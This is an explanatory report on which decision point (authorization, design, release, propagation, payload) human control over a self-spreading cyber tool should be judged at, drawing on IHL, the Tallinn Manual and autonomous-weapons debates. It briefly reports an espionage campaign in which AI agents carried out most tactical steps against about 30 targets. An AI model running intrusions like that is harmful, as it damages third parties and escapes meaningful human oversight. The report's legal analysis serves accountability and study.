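# At Which Decision Point Human Control over a Cyber Operation Should Be Assessed

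## The decisions in a cyber operation and what control over them means

A cyber operation uses software or network access to achieve an effect in or through computer systems, such as copying an enemy's files or stopping the machines that run its railways. Several people make decisions along the way. A minister or general approves the aim, engineers build the software (the *tool*), and an operator launches it against live systems. The tool may then spread from machine to machine and act with nobody watching. Anyone assessing whether humans controlled the operation has to choose which of these stages to examine, and that choice often determines the conclusion.

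Human control over a cyber operation is hard to assess because weeks can pass between the operator's last keystroke and the first damaged machine. A lawyer examining the operation finds a human firmly in charge at the keystroke but no human at all when the damage occurs.

Stuxnet, a worm that investigators discovered in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in 2010, needed a person's help to get into the plant's computers but then manipulated data there without real-time instructions from its creators (Liivoja and Väljataga, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, 2021). Liivoja and Väljataga class it as an autonomous cyber capability, meaning a tool that can perform some task without real-time interaction with a human operator. Even a list of if-then rules can meet this definition. Artificial intelligence widens the range of tasks such tools can perform. *Highly Autonomous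 Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) cites an espionage campaign, probably Chinese and state-sponsored, that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of its tactical operations, against about 30 targets. This figure covers tactical steps, so it does not show how much control the people who started the campaign had.

In a hypothetical case, two states are at war, and one builds a tool to attack the software that the enemy's army uses to manage its supplies by rail. The tool copies itself from machine to machine. On each one, it checks for a *target description*, the technical features by which it recognizes the systems it is meant to affect. If the features match, the tool runs its *payload*, the part that does the damage. Otherwise, it only spreads. It reaches 5,000 machines, of which 12 match. Ten belong to the enemy army and two to a civilian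 freight company that runs the same software. The company's machines are, by assumption, civilian objects and so not lawful targets. The tool worked on all 5,000 machines exactly as its developers wrote it.

### Who decides what

The sequence begins with *campaign authorization*, when a political or military authority approves the operation's aim, targets and limits. In the rail case, a general might approve disrupting army supply and put civilian freight off limits. The general knows why the operation matters and what else is happening in the war, but probably knows very little about how the tool distinguishes army computers from others. At least until the tool is released, the general has broader power to stop the operation than anyone else. After release, an order to stop works only if someone lower down can still reach the tool.

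Developers make the *design* decisions. They write the target description, the method of spread, the payload and any encoded constraints, which are limits written into the tool in advance on what it may affect, when, or for how long. They understand the tool best but may know little about the circumstances in which it will be used. Liivoja and Väljataga think this gap is smaller for offensive tools, because states generally build them for a single use and can study the circumstances in some detail. When a state takes a tool from stock, however, its developers will have built it without knowing which campaign it would be used in. Developers can refuse to hand over a tool, or rewrite it. Once it is running, their earlier choices, such as an expiry date or a channel for a stop command, determine what anyone else can do to halt it.

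*Release* is the act that sets the tool running. An operator performs it, usually on a commander's order. It is the last step that requires a human to act, so withholding it stops the operation. The operator and commander have the latest intelligence about the enemy's network and whatever the developers told them about the tool. The operator in the rail case could know exactly which software the tool looks for without knowing who else has bought it.

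*Propagation*, the tool's spread from one system to another, involves many small decisions, 5,000 in the example. Ordinarily no person makes them. The tool applies the developers' rules to whatever data it can read on the machine it has reached. An operator can intervene only if the tool reports back and accepts commands, and it can do neither inside a network with no outside connection.

The same goes for the *payload*, which runs twelve times in the example. Developers could have made the rail tool pause at each match and wait for an operator to decide based on what it sent back, but the tool does not pause. Once the payload has run, it is too late to stop it, and people can only repair its effects.

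Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, traces a similar chain for armed drones. Trabucco imagines a drone that requests approval for a strike, receives no reply while its operators deliberate, and fires with one second left in its window, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks the public argument that follows is wrong to focus on whether the operator had control, because the developers had already set the limits of the system's behavior and a campaign planner had already authorized it to strike in remote areas. The same reasoning applies to software, except that Trabucco's operator had a pending request and nobody receives one in the rail case. The single stage that Trabucco calls tactical planning and engagement therefore splits into release, spread and payload, with people present only at the start.

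### Three things people mean by control

Some writers call a tool "controlled" when a person set its limits beforehand. The developers of the rail tool did this when they wrote the target description, and the general did it more loosely by ruling out civilian freight. Others mean that a person looks at each machine at the moment of effect and approves or refuses. An operator would then have faced twelve decisions, and might have spared two machines after seeing a freight company's name on the screen. A third group means that the tool proceeds by default but a person can watch it and halt it.

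The power to intervene is easy to overrate, because a stop button changes little if all twelve payloads run within a minute or at four in the morning. Trabucco makes the same point about weapons, whose supervisors struggle to keep up with fast systems and lose attention when slow ones sit idle. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, ask for "timely" intervention but let the word cover anything from picoseconds to days. They also accept intervention by another system or process in place of a human. On that reading, a tool that deletes itself after ten days includes a form of intervention, even though no human acts on the tenth day. It seems clearer to count the expiry date as a limit that someone set beforehand.

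Describing humans as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop covers only part of this. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites the usual definitions, which separate weapons whose operator can override them from weapons that select targets and deliver force without any human input or interaction. Both definitions concern what a person can do while the weapon is running. The rail tool is out of the loop under these definitions, and it still would be if its developers had written a target description that only the army's ten machines could match. The labels therefore don't reflect how narrowly the developers described the target, which would have mattered most to the freight company.

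Limits set in advance, real-time decisions and the power to intervene can partly substitute for one another. Where a system cannot make an assessment that the law requires, Liivoja and Väljataga expect lawful use to depend on earlier human decisions, real-time human intervention, constraints on the environment, or most likely some mixture. They also observe that militaries want autonomy for its speed, precision and capacity to process data, and that an operator who second-guesses every step would probably defeat that purpose. Militaries therefore face steady practical pressure to rely on limits set in advance.

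These distinctions are hard to see in a missile launch because everything happens close together. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describe a pilot with only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy fighter beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and processors, and computers then guide the missile to its target. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control. They require operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure the action is lawful. They also require testing and training that make the weapon controllable, but they do not require a human to see the target. The operator of the rail tool could easily make a conscious decision but would struggle to know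 enough about the context, which is 5,000 machines that the operator has never seen.

### Why the reason for asking matters

People may assess control to find out whether someone obeyed the law, who is responsible for the harm, or whether the results matched what the people in charge intended.

In wartime the relevant law is international humanitarian law (IHL). Its principle of *distinction* requires attackers to target combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions in attack*, under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions), are the duties to verify targets, limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. All three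 rules depend on the meaning of "attack", a technical term in IHL. Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the law, gives a much-cited definition for cyber operations. This report assumes for now that the rail operation qualifies.

Changing a few facts in the example pulls the three purposes apart. Suppose that before release the commander's staff traced every known user of the software, found only the army, and had good reason to trust the result. The freight company installed its copy the following day. The commander has probably obeyed the law, judged by what anyone could have known at release, and it is hard to see whom to blame. Yet two of the twelve effects fell on the wrong people, and an assessor discovers that only by looking at the payload. (If the operator could still have learned of the new installation and halted the tool, the duty to cancel or suspend would keep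 the legal question open past release.)

Suppose instead that a developer knew civilian firms bought this software and told no one. The commander and the operator made every feasible check and met their own duties. An inquiry into responsibility would have to go back to the design stage, in which no one who decided on the attack took part.

A commander may also be lucky, ordering release without checking anything when no civilian firm happens to use the software. Every matching machine then belongs to the army, and the results are as intended. The commander still failed to take precautions, and that failure occurred at release, regardless of what the payload did afterwards.

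Responsibility also differs between a state and the individuals acting for it. Liivoja and Väljataga point out that a state whose tool breaches another state's sovereignty has committed a breach even if it did so inadvertently, whereas war crimes depend on knowledge and intent. An operator whose tool goes astray is more likely to have been negligent or reckless, and they find that existing criminal law deals poorly with both. The state could therefore be held responsible for the same two damaged machines even if no person in it is.

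Horowitz and Scharre report similar worries about autonomous weapons in general: that nobody will be accountable after a failure, that humans will stop being morally responsible for killing, and that militaries will field weapons that are lawful when they work but dangerous when they fail. The last worry is mostly about weapons producing results their users did not intend. A legal rule alone may not prevent this, because a commander can comply with the law and still have a weapon that is too unreliable to trust.

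### Meaningful human control and the individual attack

Most of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the dispute over "killer robots", and in particular from *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British organization that campaigns to limit harm from weapons. The organization shares its name with the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. *Killer Robots* responded to two inconsistent British government positions. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without referring the decision to a human, provided that its control system properly assessed the legal principles.

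Article 36 replied by demanding "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Under this standard, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for selecting a target and the weapon's likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 added that someone will always set certain parameters for a mission, and that this alone is clearly not enough. Part of its reasoning was that no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so the proportionality rule depends on a person's moral judgment, and a programmer cannot make that judgment once for every case.

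The focus on the single attack spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits Article 36 with making it central to the discussion, and Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* also calls for control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Roff and Moyes, who was managing partner of Article 36, developed the idea for UN delegates in 2016. They want control built into design beforehand and accountability afterwards, but they place the decisive judgment at the tactical level, where particular attacks take place. In their view, a general who approved the campaign cannot supply that judgment, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

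It is disputed whether any of this is already law. Article 36 conceded that existing rules do not explicitly require it, though Roff and Moyes infer case-by-case judgment from Article 57. Trabucco reads the law as requiring lawful results from any weapon, with no separate duty of human control. Governments have not settled the matter either. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty in November 2026. States gave an expert group two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) keeps pressing for meaningful human control, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued three days before the talks ended, and in a further statement after they ended without a mandate.

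Cyber tools are marginal to these talks. Liivoja and Väljataga wrote in 2021 that the UN experts had "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. Aurel Sari examines the experts' September 2026 report in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A tool that can only wreck supply software would fall outside that description.

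The idea of control over the individual attack suits a missile fairly well, because the person who fires it knows roughly where it will land, and the flight is short enough that the information behind the decision is still good on impact. It already suits some older weapons less well. Ship-mounted anti-missile systems, for example, fire automatically on sensor readings, and Article 36 records the argument that their use is lawful because operators understand the sensor and control where and for how long it runs. The operator of a self-spreading program can likewise control how long it runs by setting an expiry date, but not where it runs, since the operator does not choose the 5,000 machines.

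Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has defined in practical terms where one attack ends and the next begins. They foresaw that autonomous weapons might strike scattered objects of a single class, and they warn against stretching the word "attack" to cover such cases, because a commander then knows less and less about each target. If the rail tool's twelve payloads count as one attack, a single order at release covers them all, and the person who gave it may never have heard of the freight company. If they count as twelve attacks, Roff and Moyes's standard requires twelve human orders, but nobody is in a position to give them because the tool was built to run unattended.

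## What counts as an attack, and how many attacks one release makes

No treaty settles whether the rail tool's twelve payloads make one attack or twelve. Lawyers usually start from Rule 92 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which defines a cyber attack as "a cyber operation, whether offensive or defensive, that is reasonably expected to cause ...". The definition includes no method for counting attacks, so any count has to come from its parts and from the examples its drafters used to explain it.

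The Manual is not legally binding. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Tallinn, invited independent experts to write it. Schmitt, in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, stresses that they acted in a personal capacity and spoke for neither NATO nor any government. The experts had to agree unanimously on the wording of each rule, which they took to restate customary law, the unwritten law that binds states even without a treaty. They recorded their disagreements in a commentary. They all accepted the word "damage" in Rule 92 but disagreed about what counts as damage, so they agreed on less than the unanimous wording suggests.

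*Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) had already published the definition, in identical words, as Rule 30, with nineteen paragraphs of commentary. The 2017 edition supersedes the first and modifies some of its commentary, so the 2013 paragraphs are best read as evidence of how the experts reasoned when they settled the wording.

### The words of the definition

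The experts drew on Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, which binds the states that have joined the Protocol. It defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offense or defense. The experts concluded that an operation with violent consequences is an attack, even if the operator only types commands. They pointed out that chemical and biological weapons usually don't strike anyone with physical force either, yet everyone agrees that using them is an attack. Under this reading, someone who alters the control system of an electrical grid and causes a fire has carried out an attack.

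"Cyber operation" is the broadest term in the rule. The Manual applies it to any use of cyber capabilities to achieve an objective in or through cyberspace, so the rest of the sentence does all the narrowing. "Offensive or defensive" comes straight from Article 49: a defender who breaks into an intruder's servers and wrecks them has also carried out an attack. (An "armed attack", which entitles a state to use force in self-defense, is a separate legal idea with its own rule in the Manual.)

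The experts left the words "against the adversary" out of their definition of an attack. Read literally, those words would mean that harming civilians is never an attack, which would make the ban on attacking them meaningless. Damage to the freight company's two machines therefore counts in the same way as damage to the army's ten.

"Cause" covers harm beyond the computer that the tool enters. In the commentary's example, someone manipulates a dam's controls and floods the land downstream without harming the control system. If the rail tool's developers could foresee that stopping the supply software would also make trains collide, its release would count as an attack under any published reading of the rule. Serious illness and mental suffering severe enough to be tantamount to injury also qualify, but trivial damage does not.

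### Which of the tool's acts need control

Article 36 demands human control over each attack, as do Roff and Moyes. Under that requirement, the definition of attack determines which acts people must control and how many separate acts there are.

Much of what a cyber tool does does not count as an attack. NATO CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in the Centre's online guide to cyber law, includes national statements by Germany and Costa Rica, which both say that merely entering a network and copying data is not an attack. The rail tool did even less on 4,988 of the 5,000 machines it infected, where it found no match and moved on. None of those infections was an attack on its own, unless someone could have expected that copying the tool onto the machines would do harm, for instance by crashing old hospital computers.

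Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, describes how armed forces planning an operation ask early on whether it is an attack. If it is not, the rules limiting attacks do not apply. Some law still does. France, for example, holds that the general principles of IHL govern its operations below the threshold. But a duty of control that covers only attacks would not cover the spread, even though the spread determines which machines the payload can reach.

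One paragraph of the 2013 commentary applies the law on attacks to a cyber operation that harms nothing by itself but is an integral part of a wider operation that does, such as disabling a target's defenses before aircraft bomb it. The rail tool delivers its payload by spreading, so by the same reasoning the spread is part of the attack. The 4,988 harmless infections fall outside the definition of an attack only if an assessor separates them from the release that caused them.

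### How much damage is enough

*Twenty years on* (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, 2020) reports wide agreement that an operation is an attack if it causes death, injury or physical damage. The dispute is over a payload that stops a machine without breaking it, which may be all that the general in the rail case wants. The *CyCon 2026 Series* on Articles of War, a West Point blog about the law of war, arranges the positions from narrow to broad. The table follows that order and adds the states that hold each view, according to NATO CCDCOE and ComplexDiscovery's *When hacktivists join the fight*.

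| Harm that makes an operation an attack | What the rail payload would have to do | Who takes this view |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Ruin the computer or something it controls | Denmark, Israel, Peru |
| Loss of function that requires new parts | Leave the computer unusable until its owner replaces a component | Most of the Tallinn experts |
| Loss of function without physical damage | Stop the software and leave the hardware intact | Austria, Bolivia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, France, Germany, Guatemala, Ireland, Italy, Japan, New Zealand; the ICRC |
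| Harm to data alone | Alter delivery records while the software keeps running | Pakistan, for data essential to critical civilian infrastructure; possibly Germany |

The Tallinn experts held views across most of this range. Some thought that interfering with a machine's function was never damage. The majority counted it as damage if repair required replacing physical components, but they split over whether having to reinstall the operating system was enough. A few would have counted any loss of use, including one that the owner could fix by restoring data. Most of the group did not consider blocking email throughout a country an attack, though they saw some logic in calling it one.

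States in the same row also differ. France's 2019 position covers systems that no longer provide their service, but if the effect is temporary or reversible, it counts only when the adversary must act to restore them. Costa Rica (2023) has no such condition and counts ransomware as an attack. Italy (2021) refers to disruption of critical infrastructure, and Japan (2021) says only that an operation that neutralizes a military target may qualify, depending on the circumstances. Germany (2021) includes harmful effects on stored information, which seems to cover harm to data even when every machine keeps working.

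The United States has kept its position imprecise. Its 2021 statement accepts that cyber activities may be attacks "in certain circumstances", while the Pentagon's law of war manual treats reversible or temporary effects as signs that an operation is not an attack. For the United Kingdom (2021), a cyber operation is an attack if its effects are the same as, or similar to, those of a kinetic attack, but it does not say whether freezing a computer is similar enough to bombing one.

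The Oslo Manual, a separate expert restatement of the law, defines attacks narrowly, generally excluding acts intended to cause only a temporary loss of functionality. Its experts acknowledged that others disagree, but started from the word "violence" in Article 49 and did not think that merely switching something off was violent. The ICRC holds that disabling a computer or network during an armed conflict is an attack, whatever the means.

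Gisel and colleagues, all ICRC lawyers writing in a personal capacity, give two reasons for the wider reading. First, Article 52 of the Protocol lists "neutralization" beside destruction and capture as a possible result of attacking a military objective, and the word would be superfluous if only destruction counted. Second, rules meant to protect civilians would do little if they didn't apply when an enemy shut down a country's banks or electricity. Israel replied in 2020 that the law has required physical damage ever since "attack" became a legal term. States have never treated some forms of electronic warfare as attacks, and Israel sees no special rule that would treat software differently.

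Whether the effect is temporary seems a weak test by itself. As Gisel and colleagues point out, American aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War sometimes bombed bridges in a way that made them easier to repair, and nobody claims that those bombings were not attacks. This shows that repairable damage is still damage, but not that a frozen computer is damaged in the first place. On that point, the Oslo experts have the more natural reading of "violence".

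Suppose the rail payload freezes the supply software for three days, then releases it unchanged. Costa Rica and the ICRC would call this an attack. France probably would not, because the army only has to wait. Israel would not either, unless physical damage could be expected to follow. If the payload instead deletes the software, so that the army has to reinstall it, France would call it an attack, but Israel still would not unless physical damage could be expected.

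Schmitt observed in 2022 that, on Israel's reading, the ban on attacking civilian objects will usually not apply to cyber operations against them. A general could then order a deliberate freeze of the freight company's software without triggering a duty to control attacks. Schmitt suspects that states with strong cyber forces like the present ambiguity because it leaves them free to act. The ambiguity may last because only 37 states have published any position on international law in cyberspace, as Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, expect views to converge gradually but never become fully uniform. Until views converge, two governments can apply different law to the same release, even if their operators know the same things about the tool.

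### Malware that waits

The rail tool might reach an army computer and lie dormant for two months, until the enemy begins an offensive. The 2013 commentary treats this as an attack from the moment someone introduces the malware, even if it never activates, as long as the intended consequences are serious enough. Some of the experts held instead that there is no attack until the malware activates.

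They agreed more about interception. If a firewall or anti-virus program stops the tool, an attack has still taken place as long as the tool would probably have caused the required harm without those defenses.

The disagreement over dormant malware affects when an assessor would look for human involvement. If the attack happens when the malware is introduced, a person may well be present, with recent intelligence about the target. If it happens when the malware activates, the most recent human decision may be two months old, and a civilian firm could have bought the software in the meantime.

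The majority relied on an analogy with land mines. When states negotiated Additional Protocol I, they discussed whether laying a mine was an attack, and the "general feeling" was that an attack occurs whenever a person is "directly endangered" by a laid mine. The analogy works well for malware that an operator places by hand on a chosen computer and sets to go off later. Like a soldier who lays a mine, the operator knows where the weapon is and has created a danger that needs no further order.

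It works less well for a tool that spreads. In *Tripwires to Trojans* (Articles of War, 2025), Samuel White, a researcher on international law, notes that a related weapon, the digital booby-trap, can cross networks and borders, while a physical booby-trap stays where someone puts it. White adds that the treaty on mines and booby-traps requires armies to record where they laid their mines and to remove them after the war. Nobody could make such a record for the rail tool at release, because the tool has yet to find its targets. The phrase "directly endangered" is also hard to apply, because a mine far from anyone endangers nobody, and on release day the tool may be a dozen networks away from the first computer it will damage.

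### One, twelve or five thousand

Counting each infection as a separate attack gives 5,000 attacks, and this is the weakest of the three counts. Only about one infected machine in 400 matched the target description, so nobody could reasonably have expected harm from any particular infection. Harm was to be expected from the release as a whole, because 5,000 infections at that rate yield about twelve matching machines. The mine analogy doesn't support counting each infection, because a copy on a machine that doesn't match is like a mine that cannot go off. This count would also make human control absurd, since an operator who spent one minute on each machine would need more than 83 hours, nearly all of them spent approving harmless infections.

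Counting twelve attacks, one for each payload, is more plausible. Each payload damages a different object, the payloads may run weeks apart, and two of the objects belong to a different owner. Anyone who wants a human to judge each target will prefer this count. But it fits badly with the commentary on interception. The experts held that a blocked attack is still an attack, yet under this count, if anti-virus software had blocked the tool on all twelve machines, no payload would have run and there would have been no attacks.

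The experts' own examples support counting one release as one attack. In the commentary on attacks against civilians, they treat causing a chemical plant to explode in order to poison the people living nearby as a single attack with two objects, the plant and the population. Elsewhere they describe a hacker who carries out "seven cyber attacks" in a month against one military system, which counts the attacks by what the person did. They also say that someone who unwittingly forwards an email containing destructive malware has not carried out an attack. Only the original sender has, even though the malware needed another person's action to spread. The rail tool spreads by itself, so there is even less reason to count a new attacker or a new attack at each step.

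None of these passages was written to settle how to count attacks, and counting one release as one attack has a danger. A tool that ran for two years on three continents would still be a single attack, and its commander could treat one signed approval as enough for all of it. The Protocol limits this somewhat by banning bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. The ban implies that a single attack can strike several objectives and that some such attacks are unlawful, so counting only one attack does not make it lawful. The count also does not have to stay at one for the whole life of the tool. If the operator sends out a new target description a month later, a person has made a new decision about whom to harm, and it makes sense to count a second attack.

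The count also changes what someone has to judge. If the release counts as one attack, the commander must judge beforehand whether the expected harm to a freight company that loses two machines is excessive compared with the value of disabling ten army machines. The company's loss is treated as incidental damage. If the release counts as twelve attacks, the two at the freight company are directed at something that is not a military target, so there is no military value to weigh the harm against.

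Under the commentary, a mistaken attack on a civilian object is lawful if the attacker reasonably believed the object was a lawful target and fully met the duty to verify it. The tool found a match on the freight company's machines, but no person held a belief about those machines in particular. The only belief that can be assessed is the general one people held at release, that machines fitting the description would belong to the army. Unless the tool waits for approval before each payload, the human decision to assess is therefore the release, whether it counts as one attack or many.

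### Whose expectation counts

Rule 92 does not specify who has to expect the harm, and NATO CCDCOE notes that lawyers have said little about how the test works. The test clearly depends on the harm expected beforehand. NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 28*, a worked example, classifies an operation as an attack while it is still a plan, because the planners expect it to damage computer consoles beyond repair. The payload's later effects can be evidence of what people should have expected, but they cannot turn a release into an attack after the fact.

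The test is also largely objective. Some lawyers have argued that an attack requires a purpose to do harm, but NATO CCDCOE reports little support for this. An operation can still be an attack if its commander asked no questions and so expected no harm. Israel describes expected consequences as ones that people anticipate "with some likelihood of occurrence" and that follow closely enough from the act. Switzerland thinks a responsible actor should generally be able to assess the potential impact. Schmitt is less optimistic in the 2022 article, because attackers may lack the technology to trace an operation's consequences, and enemies disguise their networks.

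People on the same side may also expect different things. Suppose the rail tool's developers know that the payload will burn out a component, while the commander believes that it only freezes the software. Under a physical-damage threshold, only the developers expect an attack. The test is probably best read as covering whatever a reasonable commander would have learned by asking before release. Otherwise a state could avoid the law on attacks by keeping its engineers from talking to its officers. The Oslo experts thought that a commander without technical training would almost inevitably need specialists to estimate civilian damage, and the developers are the obvious people to ask.

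On this reading, "reasonably expected" ties the assessment to what people could have known by the time of release, including what the developers already knew. It doesn't require that anyone actually knew it or was in control. If a tool built only to copy files wrecked a hospital's scanners through a fault nobody could have foreseen, its release would not be an attack under Rule 92. A duty to control attacks would therefore not apply, even though the people in charge had lost control of what the tool did.

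## Control when the campaign is authorized

The general settles the operation's aim and limits before an operator releases the rail tool. The operator can refuse or delay the release but cannot change those choices. If control means setting limits in advance, there is good reason to assess it when the campaign is authorized.

The main argument for assessing control at authorization is that the person who authorizes a campaign can weigh its consequences together. Stopping the supply software for a week might help an offensive, but it might also provoke the enemy into attacking the general's own railways or leave a besieged town without food. A developer can estimate how many machines the tool will reach, and an operator can report whether there is still a way into the network, but neither has the authority to decide that a quicker advance is worth the risk of retaliation. Article 57 of Additional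 Protocol I also places its duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, which can include people well above the operator.

Roff and Moyes deny that approving a campaign can replace judgment about a particular attack. But if the campaign consists of one release, and one release is one attack, a general who approves the campaign is judging that particular attack. Their objection is stronger against a general who approves "disrupting supply" and leaves the staff to launch a dozen tools over the following year.

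### How targets get approved

NATO doctrine divides targeting into six phases, and American doctrine follows nearly the same sequence. In the rail case, the commander would first set the objective of slowing the army's supplies. Analysts would study the supply system, propose targets, and check with lawyers that each is a military objective. Planners would then compare ways of affecting each target, including the tool, a bomb, and doing nothing, and estimate the incidental damage. The commander would approve the targets and assign forces, the assigned unit would plan and carry out the mission, and analysts would assess the result.

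Armed forces call this deliberate targeting. When a target appears too late to be included in the plan, they go through a compressed version of the same steps, called dynamic targeting. The rail tool fits neither process well. Staff can use deliberate targeting to plan its release, but the tool finds its twelve machines afterwards, when nobody is going through even the compressed steps.

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that debates about autonomous weapons concentrate too much on the weapon and the person who fires it. Modern armed forces exercise much of their control through planning, when many people decide what to strike, with what, and at what risk. For example, a pilot may be ordered to drop a satellite-guided bomb on the fixed coordinates of a building thought to hold weapons. Cloud may hide the building, and even in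 clear weather the pilot could not confirm from the cockpit what is inside, so the pilot relies on planners who have already checked.

Ekelhof's argument explains why an operator's keystroke is a poor measure of control. It is harder to apply to the rail tool, because the bomb's planners had studied one building, while nobody on the general's staff had opened a file on the freight company. The unit that carries out the mission also does some of the planning after the commander has approved the target, so the argument supports examining the whole planning process more than it supports examining the commander's approval alone.

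Rules of engagement (ROE) communicate the general's limits to the people who act. They are directives on when, how far and in what manner forces may use force. J. F. R. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Netherlands Ministry of Defence writing in a personal capacity, discusses them in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021). NATO's definition also covers actions that an opponent might see as provocative, so ROE can apply to a cyber operation that damages nothing. Commanders can add directives stricter than the law, such as forbidding artillery fire unless an observer can see the target, to further reduce civilian harm.

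ROE traditionally set out when people may use a weapon and leave them to recognize the situation, which nobody can do when the rail tool finds a match. Boddens Hosang thinks the classic concept can cope with autonomous weapons and cyber operations, but that armed forces may eventually have to move from "operator-oriented to weapon-specific ROE". An operator-oriented rule for the rail case might forbid attacks on civilian freight, but operators can't apply that rule to machines they never see. A weapon-specific rule could permit the use of one version of the tool against one network until a fixed date, and staff could check all three limits before release. But whoever writes the rule must know the tool in some detail, and must rewrite the rule when developers change the tool.

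### What is public about American approvals

American presidents have changed who makes these decisions. Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20, signed in 2012 and leaked by Edward Snowden the next year, required the president's approval for operations likely to have "significant consequences", including deaths, significant property damage, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy. The process could be slow. In *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, Ashley Deeks (2020) recounts how, before Operation Glowing Symphony, agencies argued for weeks over whether to warn other countries that the United States planned to sabotage servers on their territory used by the Islamic State.

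Donald Trump replaced the directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is classified. According to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, it delegated the defense secretary's authority so that the military's Cyber Command could move faster. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* describes this as authority to start operations without first asking the White House. The Congressional Research Service (2025) more cautiously describes it as additional authority for "certain" operations. Deeks reports that Congress struggled for months to see the memorandum, so the legislators who oversee the military did not know the approval rules for some time.

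The Biden administration began a review of NSPM-13. In December 2025 the second Trump administration was planning to re-examine it too, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025). Any revision may also be classified.

The public procedure for law enforcement is more detailed. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of August 12, allows vetted companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under government control. One official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must review every proposed operation, and the company needs written approval before it acts. The officials cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company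 that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits must stop and report it.

*Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* finds similarities between these rules and NSPM-13's approval process, so they may give some idea of how the military handles approval. But the rules are incomplete. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* criticizes the memorandum for lacking key details, and the published text gives the two officials 60 days to write the operating procedures.

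Germany gives its parliament a say that the US Congress usually lacks. Deeks notes that the German Constitutional Court requires the government to get parliament's approval before sending armed forces abroad for non-defensive purposes. If danger is imminent, the government may act first but must then seek approval promptly. The US executive accepts that it needs prior approval only when an operation is large enough to be "war in a constitutional sense", and Deeks thinks a cyber operation would almost never qualify. But the German rule concerns the deployment of forces, and it is less clear how it applies to a tool released from an office in Germany. Parliament could also approve a deployment without being told about the tools the forces will use.

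### Approving an aim without understanding the tool

The general in the rail case probably can't read the tool's code, but that alone doesn't rule out control. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* points out that nobody expects commanders to master the physics of bombs. They need to understand a weapon's risks, which specialists can explain. For example, a general who knows a bomb's blast radius can decide whether to use it near a school.

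The reach of a cyber tool is less predictable than a blast radius. Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber C2*, a paper from Australia's defense research agency, stress that small changes to software or networks can have dramatic consequences and that interconnection spreads effects far from where they begin. For the rail tool, the nearest equivalent is the set of machines that match the target description. That set changes whenever someone installs or removes the software.

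The set includes the freight company's two machines, which the general never meant to hit. The general could have found this problem without reading any code, by asking the staff who else uses the software and how they know.

The answer may be wrong even if everyone is honest. Deeks describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) unintentionally misled the court that supervised its program for collecting telephone records. The Director of National Intelligence blamed the complexity of the technology and the lack of a shared understanding among parts of the agency. The judges had real authority over the program but supervised it based on an inaccurate description.

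Salmond and colleagues define command as expressing intent and exercising authority, and control as carrying out, monitoring and correcting an operation to match that intent. Authorization is mostly command. The general also has control if reports come back and corrections can reach the tool, but Salmond and colleagues warn that even measuring what a cyber operation has achieved is hard. Inside a closed network, where reports cannot get out and corrections cannot get in, only the developers' limits still constrain the tool. If "no civilian freight" never became part of the code or the release plan, the general expressed an intent but had no control over whether the tool spared such freight.

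### Delegated and standing approval

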